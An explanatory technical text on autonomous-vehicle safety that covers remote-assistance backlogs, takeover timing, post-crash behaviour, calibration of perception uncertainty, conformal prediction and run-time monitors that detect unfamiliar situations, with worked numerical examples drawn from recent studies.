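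A backlog can form quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each handle 120 requests an hour, or 2,400 between them. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, the workers have spare capacity. If a power failure raises this to three requests per car, 600 requests are still waiting after an hour, and the next car to join the queue waits 15 minutes. Stopped cars can then block others, which generates more requests. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car separately.

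Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His distinction is useful because each car's request could be reasonable while the fleet's total demand was unmanageable. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It later gave them information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but a company also needs a plan for when the mobile network fails, because the San Francisco power failure disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Axios warns that hundreds of immobile cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire.

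### Handing over to a person in the car

After a Level 3 car asks the driver to take over, UN Regulation 157 normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before starting its own stopping manoeuvre. The car may act sooner after a severe failure.

At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. If nobody responds to its takeover request in that time and it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 35 metres to stop. It therefore has to make the request about 200 metres before its operating limit to be sure of stopping in time. At 130 km/h, it needs about 520 metres.

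A car can easily request a takeover well in advance when the limit is the end of a mapped motorway, but it may not detect a fog bank or a fallen load so far ahead. A takeover request can't protect anyone from a danger three seconds away, so the system must be able to brake or change lanes itself.

The person also needs to know what is happening on the road. Someone who has just looked up from a film may grab the wheel within two seconds and steer into a car in the next lane. Another proposal for interpreting the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, defines the areas relevant to driving as the mirrors, windows, windscreen and instruments. A suitable user might need to have looked at one or several of these, depending on the situation. Checking where someone has looked is better than checking only for hands on the wheel, though it can't establish that they understood what they saw.

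### Pulling over, stopping and moving again

If no one can take over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Pulling over gets it out of traffic, but requires working steering, a clear place to stop and accurate information about what is around and underneath the car. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes and may be the safest choice on a quiet street. A car stopped in a freeway lane is a serious hazard, so it may be safer to continue slowly to an exit if its steering and sensors still work.

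Pulling over after a crash can cause further harm if the software misclassifies the crash, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software to keep them stationary after similar crashes.

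Pulling over is often sensible after a minor bump, and the Cruise software applied that reasonable rule to a collision it had misclassified. When a car can't identify what it has hit, it is safer for it to stay where it is until a person has checked.

A Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the collision. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the side of the road. Staying in the lane briefly blocked traffic, but it avoided the error that had injured the pedestrian in San Francisco.

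A car also needs a reliable rule for ending a stop. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars were failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Losing sight of an officer isn't permission to proceed, so the car should keep track of why it stopped and wait for evidence that the reason no longer applies.

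## Calibrating the system's estimates of its own uncertainty

A rule such as "slow down once the probability of a construction zone exceeds 1%" works only if the car's probabilities are roughly right. If the software outputs 0.5% in situations where 5% turn out to be construction zones, the car will enter those zones at full speed. Engineers therefore have to measure how well the probabilities match observed frequencies and correct them where they don't.

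### Where a confidence value comes from

The cheapest source is the score that a neural network produces anyway. For each possible object, a detector computes a raw number, the logit, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 2.2 gives a score of 90%, but the formula doesn't ensure that nine in ten such detections are correct. The score mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty of kinds found in the training data, such as whether a distant shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian. An object unlike anything in that data may still get a high score.

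Deep ensembles also estimate epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Suppose six networks all give 60% for a pedestrian. They agree that the image is ambiguous. If three give 95% and three give 25%, the average is still 60%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't settle the question. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, separates the two cases:

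disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

This difference is zero when all six networks give 60%, and 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42 bits when they split. Six networks need about six times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running the same image through one network several times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. It avoids training and storing extra networks, but still requires repeated runs.

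For quantities such as an object's position, a network can predict a variance along with its best estimate. A common training loss is

loss = ½ × (error² / variance + log(variance))

If the error is 2 metres, a predicted variance of 0.25 gives a loss of 7.3, a variance of 4 gives 1.2 and a variance of 100 gives 2.3. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a variance that matches its typical squared error. Predicting the variance this way takes a single run of the network and captures mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Path predictors often output a variance for each future moment, or several weighted paths when a vehicle might either turn or go straight.

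### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups predictions by confidence and plots the share that were correct against the average confidence in each group. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and overconfident groups fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all cases × |average confidence − share correct|)

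Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects at 90% confidence, of which 820 are real, and 500 at 60%, of which 300 are real. The gaps are 8 percentage points and zero, so

ECE = (1,000/1,500 × 8) + (500/1,500 × 0) = 5.3 percentage points

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the detection was right and 0 if it was wrong:

(820 × 0.1² + 180 × 0.9² + 300 × 0.4² + 200 × 0.6²) / 1,500 = 0.183

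Lower is better for both measures, but they measure different things. Changing every 90% confidence to 82% would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.178. A detector that gave all 1,500 objects a confidence of 74.7%, the overall share correct, would also have an ECE of zero. But its confidences wouldn't help in deciding which detections to doubt, and its Brier score would be worse, at 0.189.

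Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor guide at the reliability levels that driving requires. If a detector reports 99.999% confidence for a group of cases and is right in 99.9% of them, the gap is only about 0.1 percentage points, but errors are 100 times as common as the confidence implies. ECE also leaves out pedestrians the detector fails to detect, because they have no confidence value to check, so a detector can have an excellent ECE and still miss many people.

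Small groups of predictions add random error to calibration checks. *EGT* (2026) predicts a robot's chance of completing a path and compares the predictions with 650 simulated attempts. In one low-confidence group, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 13% to 33%, entirely above the average prediction, so those predictions were too pessimistic. When the predicted chance was 100%, the robot succeeded slightly less often than that, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

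### Temperature scaling

The standard correction leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Engineers run the network on a calibration set, which is labelled data that they didn't use for training. They then divide every logit by the same number *T*, the temperature:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit/*T*))

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. A computer finds the *T* that makes the recorded outcomes most probable, and the car uses it on new data.

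For the 1,500 detections above, the best *T* is about 1.43. It lowers 90% to 82.3%, which is almost exactly right, but it also lowers 60% to 57%, although 60% was already correct. The ECE falls from 5.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Temperature scaling never changes the order of a detector's scores, so a phantom pedestrian that scored higher than a real one before the correction still does afterwards.

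Two other methods are more flexible. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logit, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the scores. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, compared such corrections on nuScenes, a widely used collection of urban driving recordings. They tested a camera detector and a lidar detector, using 40% of the validation data for calibration and the rest for testing. They also tested both on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as excess brightness, at three strengths. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, with ten object classes counting equally:

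| Correction | Camera | Lidar | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression, all classes together | 7.5 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

Fitting the correction separately for each class made a large difference because common objects otherwise dominate it. With isotonic regression, separate fitting cut the lidar detector's error from 9.9 to 1.9 points.

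Ensembles of six networks did badly in the same benchmark. Their calibration errors, 9.1 points for the camera and 16.0 for lidar, were slightly higher than those of the uncorrected scores. The camera detector's accuracy also fell, from 38.3 to 33.2 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the networks' boxes, which tended to combine neighbouring small objects such as traffic cones. The result is better evidence against this way of merging boxes than against ensembles in general.

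### Positions and future paths

A predicted position is rarely exactly right, so calibration for positions concerns intervals. If a detector gives an object's position with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and assumes bell-shaped errors, the true position should lie within 0.98 metres of the estimate 95% of the time. If the errors really have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the true position will lie within that distance only 67% of the time. Miscalibration area is the average gap between the expected and actual percentages, across all levels from 0% to 100%. In the benchmark by Beemelmanns and colleagues, it was 4.4 percentage points for the camera detector's predicted positions, and 1.7 after they rescaled the variances for each class. Both figures cover only detections that matched a real object, so they exclude the worst mistakes.

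Uncertainty about future paths is harder to calibrate because it grows with time and the errors at successive moments are related. Suppose a predictor draws a region around a cyclist's expected position at each of 12 moments, and each region has a 90% chance of containing the cyclist. If the errors were independent, the cyclist would stay inside all 12 regions only 28% of the time. In practice the figure is between 28% and 90%, because a cyclist who has left one region is likely to be outside the next one too. Each region needs a 99.2% chance of containing the cyclist to guarantee 90% for the whole path, however the errors are related.

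Calibration of path predictors has had relatively little attention. The review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or complex ones. These errors make a car drive too cautiously in familiar scenes and take too much risk in the others.

### Conformal prediction

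Conformal prediction takes its margins from a model's past errors, so it doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of uncertainty. Suppose engineers want a circle around each predicted position that misses the true position at most 10% of the time. They apply the predictor to a calibration set of *n* cases, measure how far off each prediction was, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The radius of the circle is the *k*-th smallest error, where

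*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − permitted miss rate), rounded up

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% miss rate, the radius of the circle around the predicted position is the 901st smallest error. The new true position then has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the circle, because a new case from the same source as the calibration cases is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistics. The guarantee holds even for a bad predictor, but the circle will be large. For classification, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, such as "cyclist or pedestrian", instead of a circle.

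*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the method to 49,787 recorded road users from nuScenes. A deliberately simple predictor holds each one's current speed and heading constant for six seconds. With 1,000 calibration cases, the circles contained the true position 90.1% of the time, but their average radius was 24 metres. A car that tried to stay out of such circles could hardly cross a junction. A better predictor would shrink them, so an accurate model is still needed even with the guarantee.

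Very low miss rates need very large calibration sets. The *k*-th smallest error exists only if *k* is no greater than *n*, which requires

*n* ≥ 1 / (permitted miss rate) − 1

A target of one miss in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration cases. With 99,998, the formula sets the radius to the 99,999th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the radius has to be infinite. With exactly 99,999, the radius is the largest error in the set, so a single mislabelled case could determine it.

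Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. In the nuScenes experiment, only 55% of the calibration sets produced circles with true coverage of at least 90%. To be 95% confident that a particular set is good enough for a miss rate of one in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 cases. Showing directly that a car hits fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 takes the same number of collision-free encounters, so although conformal prediction can make good use of data, it can't prove a rare failure rate with fewer cases than direct testing.

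### When conditions change

Researchers have long known that systems can be overconfident and that the degree of overconfidence depends on conditions. Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling as a correction in 2017, and by 2021 Christian Tomani and colleagues had shown that corrections fitted to familiar images can fail on unfamiliar ones. More recent work has tried to adapt the corrections to the input.

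On the corrupted data in the table above, a single temperature barely helps the camera detector, reducing its error from 13.0 to 12.3 points. Isotonic regression for each class helps more, removing over 40% of the camera detector's error and more than two-thirds of the lidar detector's. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary corrections perform close to the uncorrected model under such conditions, but these figures of theirs are more encouraging.

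The new method also measures how closely each detected object resembles the training data and adjusts the correction to match. With isotonic regression for each class, this lowers the error on corrupted data by only another 0.2 points for both detectors. It helps more on a measure that includes how accurately the detector places each box, cutting the lidar error from 11.1 to 9.3 points. The similarity check takes about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, or 0.6 milliseconds with a simpler version that is almost as good.

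Conformal guarantees also depend on the test conditions being similar to the calibration conditions. In the nuScenes experiment, calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on vehicles that were turning reduced coverage from 90% to 67%, so about one prediction in three was wrong by more than the margin. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference to the typical errors. The predictor's errors depended more on how vehicles moved than on which city they were in, and every car meets turning vehicles at ordinary junctions.

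Coverage can also become too high. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates path predictions on traffic slower than 5 metres per second and tests them on faster traffic, where coverage rises from 89.7% to 99.8%. Fast vehicles tend to follow straighter paths, which are easier to predict, so the margins are larger than necessary. The paper concludes that coverage never drops when speed changes, but it tests only the change from slow to fast traffic. Margins calibrated on fast traffic would probably be too small for slow traffic.

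*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes weighting the calibration cases as a remedy when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and outcome doesn't. If night driving makes up 1% of the calibration cases but 10% of a taxi's work, each night case should get about ten times its original weight. The guarantee holds only if the weights are right and the relationship itself doesn't change, as it would if pedestrians behaved differently on ice. For gradual changes, engineers can give recent cases more weight, which keeps the coverage approximately right as long as the drift is limited.

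Another remedy is to enlarge the margin by an assumed amount. In the experiment with turning vehicles, allowing for 8 metres of extra error restored coverage to 92% but increased the average radius from 20 to 31 metres. Someone has to choose the 8 metres in advance, and the calibration data alone can't show how different future conditions will be. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use an AI model to generate examples of changed environments and add a margin for the difference between generated and real behaviour. They report safe planning under several kinds of change, but only in a simulator of moving crowds.

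### Good averages that hide bad conditions

Calibration can fail for one group of cases even when the overall conditions haven't changed. Suppose a detector reports 10,000 objects at 90% confidence:

| Conditions | Detections at 90% | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 8,300 | 92.2% |
| Night | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The detector's calibration error is zero overall, but at night the detector is wrong three times as often as its confidence suggests. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because average confidence already matches average accuracy. The same can happen in rain, and the problem is harder to see for rare objects. If 20 of the 10,000 detections were wheelchairs and all 20 were wrong, the overall calibration error would change by at most 0.2 percentage points.

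Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee is also an average over all conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests this with mixtures of 26 groups of data. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some of the mixtures. Setting the margin for the worst case met the target for every mixture but made the prediction sets far too large. A car using that approach would be as cautious on a clear afternoon as on a wet night. Methods that estimated which groups were present kept the coverage close to the target.

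Engineers can instead calibrate each condition separately, as Beemelmanns and colleagues did for each object class, but this leaves less data for each one. Ten object classes, day and night, and dry, wet and snowy roads make 60 combinations, so 60,000 calibration cases would give an average of only 1,000 each. Some combinations will have fewer, and wheelchairs on snowy roads at night may not appear at all. The car also has to identify which condition applies, and it can get that wrong.

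### Forecasting safety from camera images

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) estimate the probability that a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames ahead, using a short history of camera images and control commands but no map or measured position. This estimate indicates whether the car is about to become unsafe, which confidence in a single detection doesn't show.

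Mao and colleagues tested a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car with a camera on a two-lane track. For the small car, "safe" meant staying in the right lane. Some of their eight predictors estimated safety directly from images, while others first forecast the future scene and then judged whether it was safe. To calibrate these estimates, they tried several standard corrections, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

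These are the results for the small physical car with a plain image-recognition network:

| Frames ahead | ECE before correction | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after | Unsafe cases labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.6 points | 2.9 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 60 | 18.1 | 6.1 | 0.245 | 0.129 | 37% |
| 90 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 0.268 | 0.216 | 43% |

The correction reduced ECE in 71 of the 72 combinations of predictor, vehicle and time horizon. But at 90 frames this network's corrected Brier score was 0.216, only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Several of the other predictors had much better Brier scores at that horizon, the best being 0.073. The last column, which is based on the network's plain "safe" or "unsafe" answers, shows that it often fails to recognise danger well in advance.

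Mao and colleagues also use conformal prediction to put a limit on the remaining calibration error. For the physical car, the average limit is 6.3 percentage points, so a forecast of 90% becomes a range of roughly 84% to 96%. On test data, the actual error stayed within the limit 98.5% of the time. But each limit applies to the average of a group of similar forecasts, so the chance of staying safe at a particular moment may fall outside the range.

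The guarantee also assumes that new drives resemble the recorded ones. Mao and colleagues expect unfamiliar situations to produce wider ranges, which would serve as a warning, but this may not happen because the calibration data fixes the width for each group of forecasts. An unfamiliar scene with a forecast of 99% gets the same narrow range as familiar scenes with that forecast.

In the paper's tests on a simulated racing car, the network that judges safety labelled 0.4% of unsafe cases as safe on normal images, but 53% on distorted images produced by the forecasting model. Adapting the network to each new image reduced the 53% to 7%. The adaptation creates several altered copies of the image and adjusts the network until its answers for them agree and are more confident. This could also make a network more confident in a wrong answer.

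The study used simulators and a small car because it needed many examples of failure. Labelling more than 10,000 images for the small car took 5 to 10 hours. Collecting as many examples of real cars leaving their lanes would be much harder. The study doesn't show that its calibration would carry over to public roads.

### Using uncertainty to control speed

Better estimates improve safety only if they change how the car drives. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, 2026) note that the usual training loss for path predictors can leave them overconfident or underconfident. They propose a loss that rewards calibration, and a planner using the recalibrated predictions performed better in scenarios taken from real recordings. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*,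 2026) compared two driving pipelines in simulation and found that the one that passed perception uncertainty on to later stages coped better with complex scenarios, where the car's actions affect what happens next.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a real racing car that follows tracks marked with cones. A network classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. It can assign belief to a set of options, such as "medium or hard left", when the image doesn't distinguish between them. On 184 test images, the network was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

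The car's speed depended on the entropy of the classification:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop |

The car slowed mainly at complex turns on a normal track, but on a track with fallen and randomly placed cones it slowed for long periods and often almost stopped. This shows that an uncertainty estimate can control a real vehicle in real time, though Manchingal and colleagues don't report whether it prevented any mistakes.

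They also claim better calibration for their network but give no ECE or Brier score. Their evidence is that entropy was higher on 268 deliberately confusing images than on ordinary ones. That makes entropy useful as a warning, but doesn't show how often the network is wrong at a given entropy. The thresholds also look lenient. With seven kinds of track to choose from, entropy can't exceed 2.8 bits, and 2.2 bits is the uncertainty of an even choice between four or five of them, so the car kept its full speed until the network was very uncertain which way the track went. Choosing thresholds by risk would require the error rate at each level of entropy, and 184 ordinary test images are too few to measure that for seven kinds of track.

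## Detecting unfamiliar situations and likely errors while driving

A car's confidence estimates can be well calibrated in the conditions its engineers tested but badly wrong in others. Many designs therefore add a run-time monitor, which checks the driving system as it runs and raises a warning or triggers a safer response. Nearly every monitor computes a score from its observations and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score may measure unfamiliarity, disagreement, likely error or physical danger.

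### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from a model's training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that detecting such inputs is a different problem from predicting a model's errors. A model can handle an input outside its training data correctly. For example, a detector trained on ordinary bicycles may recognise a cargo bike, and an alarm would then slow the car unnecessarily. Models also make errors on inputs that closely resemble their training data, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss those errors.

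Suppose a car encounters 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom have an unfamiliar posture or outfit. It misses 20% of the unfamiliar pedestrians (40) and 1% of the rest (98). The car is 20 times as likely to miss an unfamiliar pedestrian, but most of the pedestrians it misses look familiar. A perfect detector of unfamiliar pedestrians would therefore catch only 40 of the 138 misses, or 29%, and would raise 160 unnecessary alarms for unfamiliar pedestrians the car didn't miss.

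Detecting unfamiliarity is still worthwhile because nobody has measured the error rate in situations that the test data doesn't contain.

### Distance from the training data

As a neural network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called internal features. One type of monitor compares these features with those from the training images and classifies the image as unfamiliar if they are very different.

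Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. They compressed the features to 128 numbers and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. The score for a new image is

novelty = −log(density of its features under the fitted mixture)

To set the threshold, they held back a tenth of the training recordings and chose the value that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This method requires examples of known errors. Without them, engineers can choose a value that only, say, 5% of normal images exceed.

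A frame counted as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The best density monitor had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen failed frame had a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor flagged 16% of the frames, and their average error was 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. Frames with unusual features therefore tended to have worse maps, but the difference was modest.

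*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains why such monitors miss some unfamiliar inputs. A network learns features that help with its task, and these may not distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. If it learned only to tell cars from lorries, a horse-drawn cart might produce almost the same features as a lorry. The best way to measure distance also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which engineers don't know in advance.

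Single frames can also look normal while a problem builds up over time. Software that predicts where a cyclist will go can compare its prediction with the cyclist's actual position a moment later. A standard method of change detection adds up the evidence from these errors:

total = max(0, previous total + log(likelihood of the error if conditions have changed / likelihood if they haven't))

If each error is 1.5 times as likely under changed conditions, the total rises by about 0.4 per error and passes a threshold of 6 after 15 errors, even though no single error stands out. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) adapts the idea to traffic, where errors normally rise and fall as the car moves between situations such as following and turning. It models these switches so that an ordinary turn doesn't trigger an alarm. The method suits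 gradual changes, such as driving into snow, but is too slow for an obstacle one second ahead.

### Counting what the training data contained

Internal features are hard for people to interpret. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, measured familiarity with descriptions that engineers can read. They turned recorded driving scenes into graphs of lanes, crossings and road users, and searched each graph for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following another vehicle. They then counted how often the same combination of patterns occurred in a planner's training data:

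competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

coverage = min(*n*, number of occurrences) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of examples that counts as enough. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three measures: the variety of objects, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and the demands of surrounding traffic. If *n* is 2,000, a combination that occurs 500 times and has a complexity of 0.3 has a competence of 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175.

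Braat and colleagues trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and compared its competence scores with its errors in Boston. The correlations, between −0.09 and −0.10, were statistically significant, but competence explained only about 1% of the variation in errors. The share of paths that ended more than two metres from the recorded one even rose from the lowest competence scores to the middle ones. In one low-competence scene, the planner correctly kept the car stationary behind another vehicle.

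The weakness probably comes partly from the graphs leaving out information such as traffic lights and how a situation develops over time. The formula also limits competence in complex scenes, however many examples the planner has learned from. The most complex scenes in the data scored about 0.55 for complexity, so their competence could never exceed 0.45.

The study used only logged data and set no alarm threshold, so for now the method is more useful for deciding what data to collect than for warning a moving car. For example, the Singapore data contains 116,838 scenes on straight roads but only 287 on roundabouts.

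### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it learns only from normal driving, it should rebuild normal scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor's score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind. It fits a curve to the reconstruction errors from normal driving and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed it. In tests with artificially added anomalies, two versions of SelfOracle predicted 77% and 72% of the driving system's failures, with false-alarm rates of 11% and 10%. DeepRoad, an earlier monitor, predicted 32% with a false-alarm rate of 9%. SelfOracle still performed fairly well six seconds before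 a failure, but according to the paper, early warning may have been easier because the anomalies grew steadily worse along each track.

Reconstruction error is useful for detecting changes that affect much of the image, such as fog or a dirty lens, but small objects have little effect on it. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 60 tall covers less than 0.1% of a two-megapixel image, so failing to reconstruct the pedestrian at all may leave the average error almost unchanged. The score also depends only on the image, so it can't be used to detect a bad driving decision on an ordinary-looking street.

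### Disagreement between sensors or models

A car with several perception systems can compare their outputs. The score is the difference between these outputs, such as the distance between two estimates of an object's position. Engineers set the threshold based on how large a difference would be dangerous. Unlike the monitors above, this comparison can catch errors on familiar inputs, as long as the systems don't all make the same error.

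The earlier example of two sensors shows how much depends on that condition. Each sensor missed 1 pedestrian in 300, and a tenth of those misses had a cause that made both sensors fail. The sensors would disagree in about 1 encounter in 167, and those disagreements make up 95% of the encounters in which at least one sensor fails. In the other 5%, both miss the pedestrian, so there is no disagreement to detect. These are also the most dangerous cases, because neither sensor can trigger the brakes.

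*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a disagreement check with a novelty detector and tests both on a real Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. The disagreement check, called the function monitor, calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. It then compares the class, distance and size of the objects that the camera and lidar systems each detect within that zone. Ignoring objects outside the zone avoids many harmless mismatches, because the two sensors have different ranges and fields of view.

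In the test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera system classified it as a truck, while the lidar system did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

The full design runs several perception models and excludes any whose output differs from the majority's. With only two models, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but can't identify which. Stopping was reasonable here because a box in the road is an obstacle whatever is printed on it, but on a motorway, an emergency stop for every mismatch could cause a collision.

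The second part, the anomaly monitor, checks camera images with methods such as autoencoders. It flagged a person lying in the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After engineers retrained the perception model on that recording, the car recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that recording and retraining worked for one scene, but not that the car would recognise other people lying in other positions.

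An anomaly should also make the car switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning, which groups lidar points into clusters and matches them to rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A person lying down may fit neither shape, so the backup could struggle with the same scene that triggered the switch. Aslam and colleagues haven't yet validated the switch. They tested the two monitors separately and report no detection or false-alarm rates, so the trial shows that the monitors can run on a car but not how reliable they are.

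### Learning to predict errors

Engineers can train a second model to predict when the driving software will fail, instead of measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. Researchers call this introspection. Engineers run the driving software on recordings where the right answer is known, label each failure, and train the second model to recognise what came before it. The second model then estimates the probability of failure, and engineers set the threshold for flagging a likely failure using recordings that weren't used to train that model.

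In tests by Advani and colleagues, training a predictor on LaneSegNet's internal features worked better than novelty detection, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78. But another predictor reached 0.825 using only the finished lane map, with clues such as low confidence, uneven lane widths and duplicate lanes. Adding the internal features to the second predictor did not clearly improve it.

Advani and colleagues found the same pattern with VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. A predictor using VAD's internal planning features scored 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the path the human driver took. That definition may favour the second predictor, which uses one of the two paths being compared. They therefore repeated the test with other kinds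 of failure, such as getting too close to another road user, and internal features still added no clear benefit.

These results come from logged data and compressed summaries of the features, and richer summaries might do better. The results are encouraging for outside evaluators, who may be able to build a useful monitor without access to a company's network. But even the better predictor missed many errors. After it rejected the riskiest 40% of LaneSegNet's frames, 23% of the remaining frames were failures.

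An error predictor's main weakness is that it learns only from the failures in its training data. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) is meant to reduce this problem by searching for the predictor's mistakes. Its monitor reads the messages passing between perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates the probability of a collision within the next few seconds. A search then creates new simulated scenarios similar to the ones the monitor got wrong, while avoiding situations it has already explored thoroughly. The monitor retrains on the results, and the cycle repeats.

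EvoEye was tested on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the CARLA simulator. At a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, the monitor detected more of the frames leading up to a collision than the best existing method, by 38 percentage points in one setting and 30 in the other. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in 2.8 seconds and can stop in about 26, assuming a half-second reaction and braking of 5 m/s². But half of the warnings in that setting gave less than 2.8 seconds' notice. A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a monitor that produces a new score many times a second.

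### Asking for guidance and learning from it

A warning can also help a system decide what to learn. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built SAGE, which hands control to an expert when predicted risk is high and later learns from what the expert did. It uses an ensemble of networks that predict what will happen after each action. From their predictions it calculates a score that Hu and colleagues call fear:

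fear = *β* × predicted probability of a safety violation + (1 − *β*) × uncertainty

The constant *β* sets the balance between the two. A second number, called curiosity, is the difference between the predicted next state and the one that actually followed. It measures novelty and adjusts the threshold:

threshold = maximum − curiosity × (maximum − minimum)

with curiosity scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6. A fear score of 0.4 triggers no takeover on a familiar road with a curiosity of 0.25, where the threshold is 0.5. On an unfamiliar road with a curiosity of 0.75, the threshold falls to 0.3 and the expert takes over.

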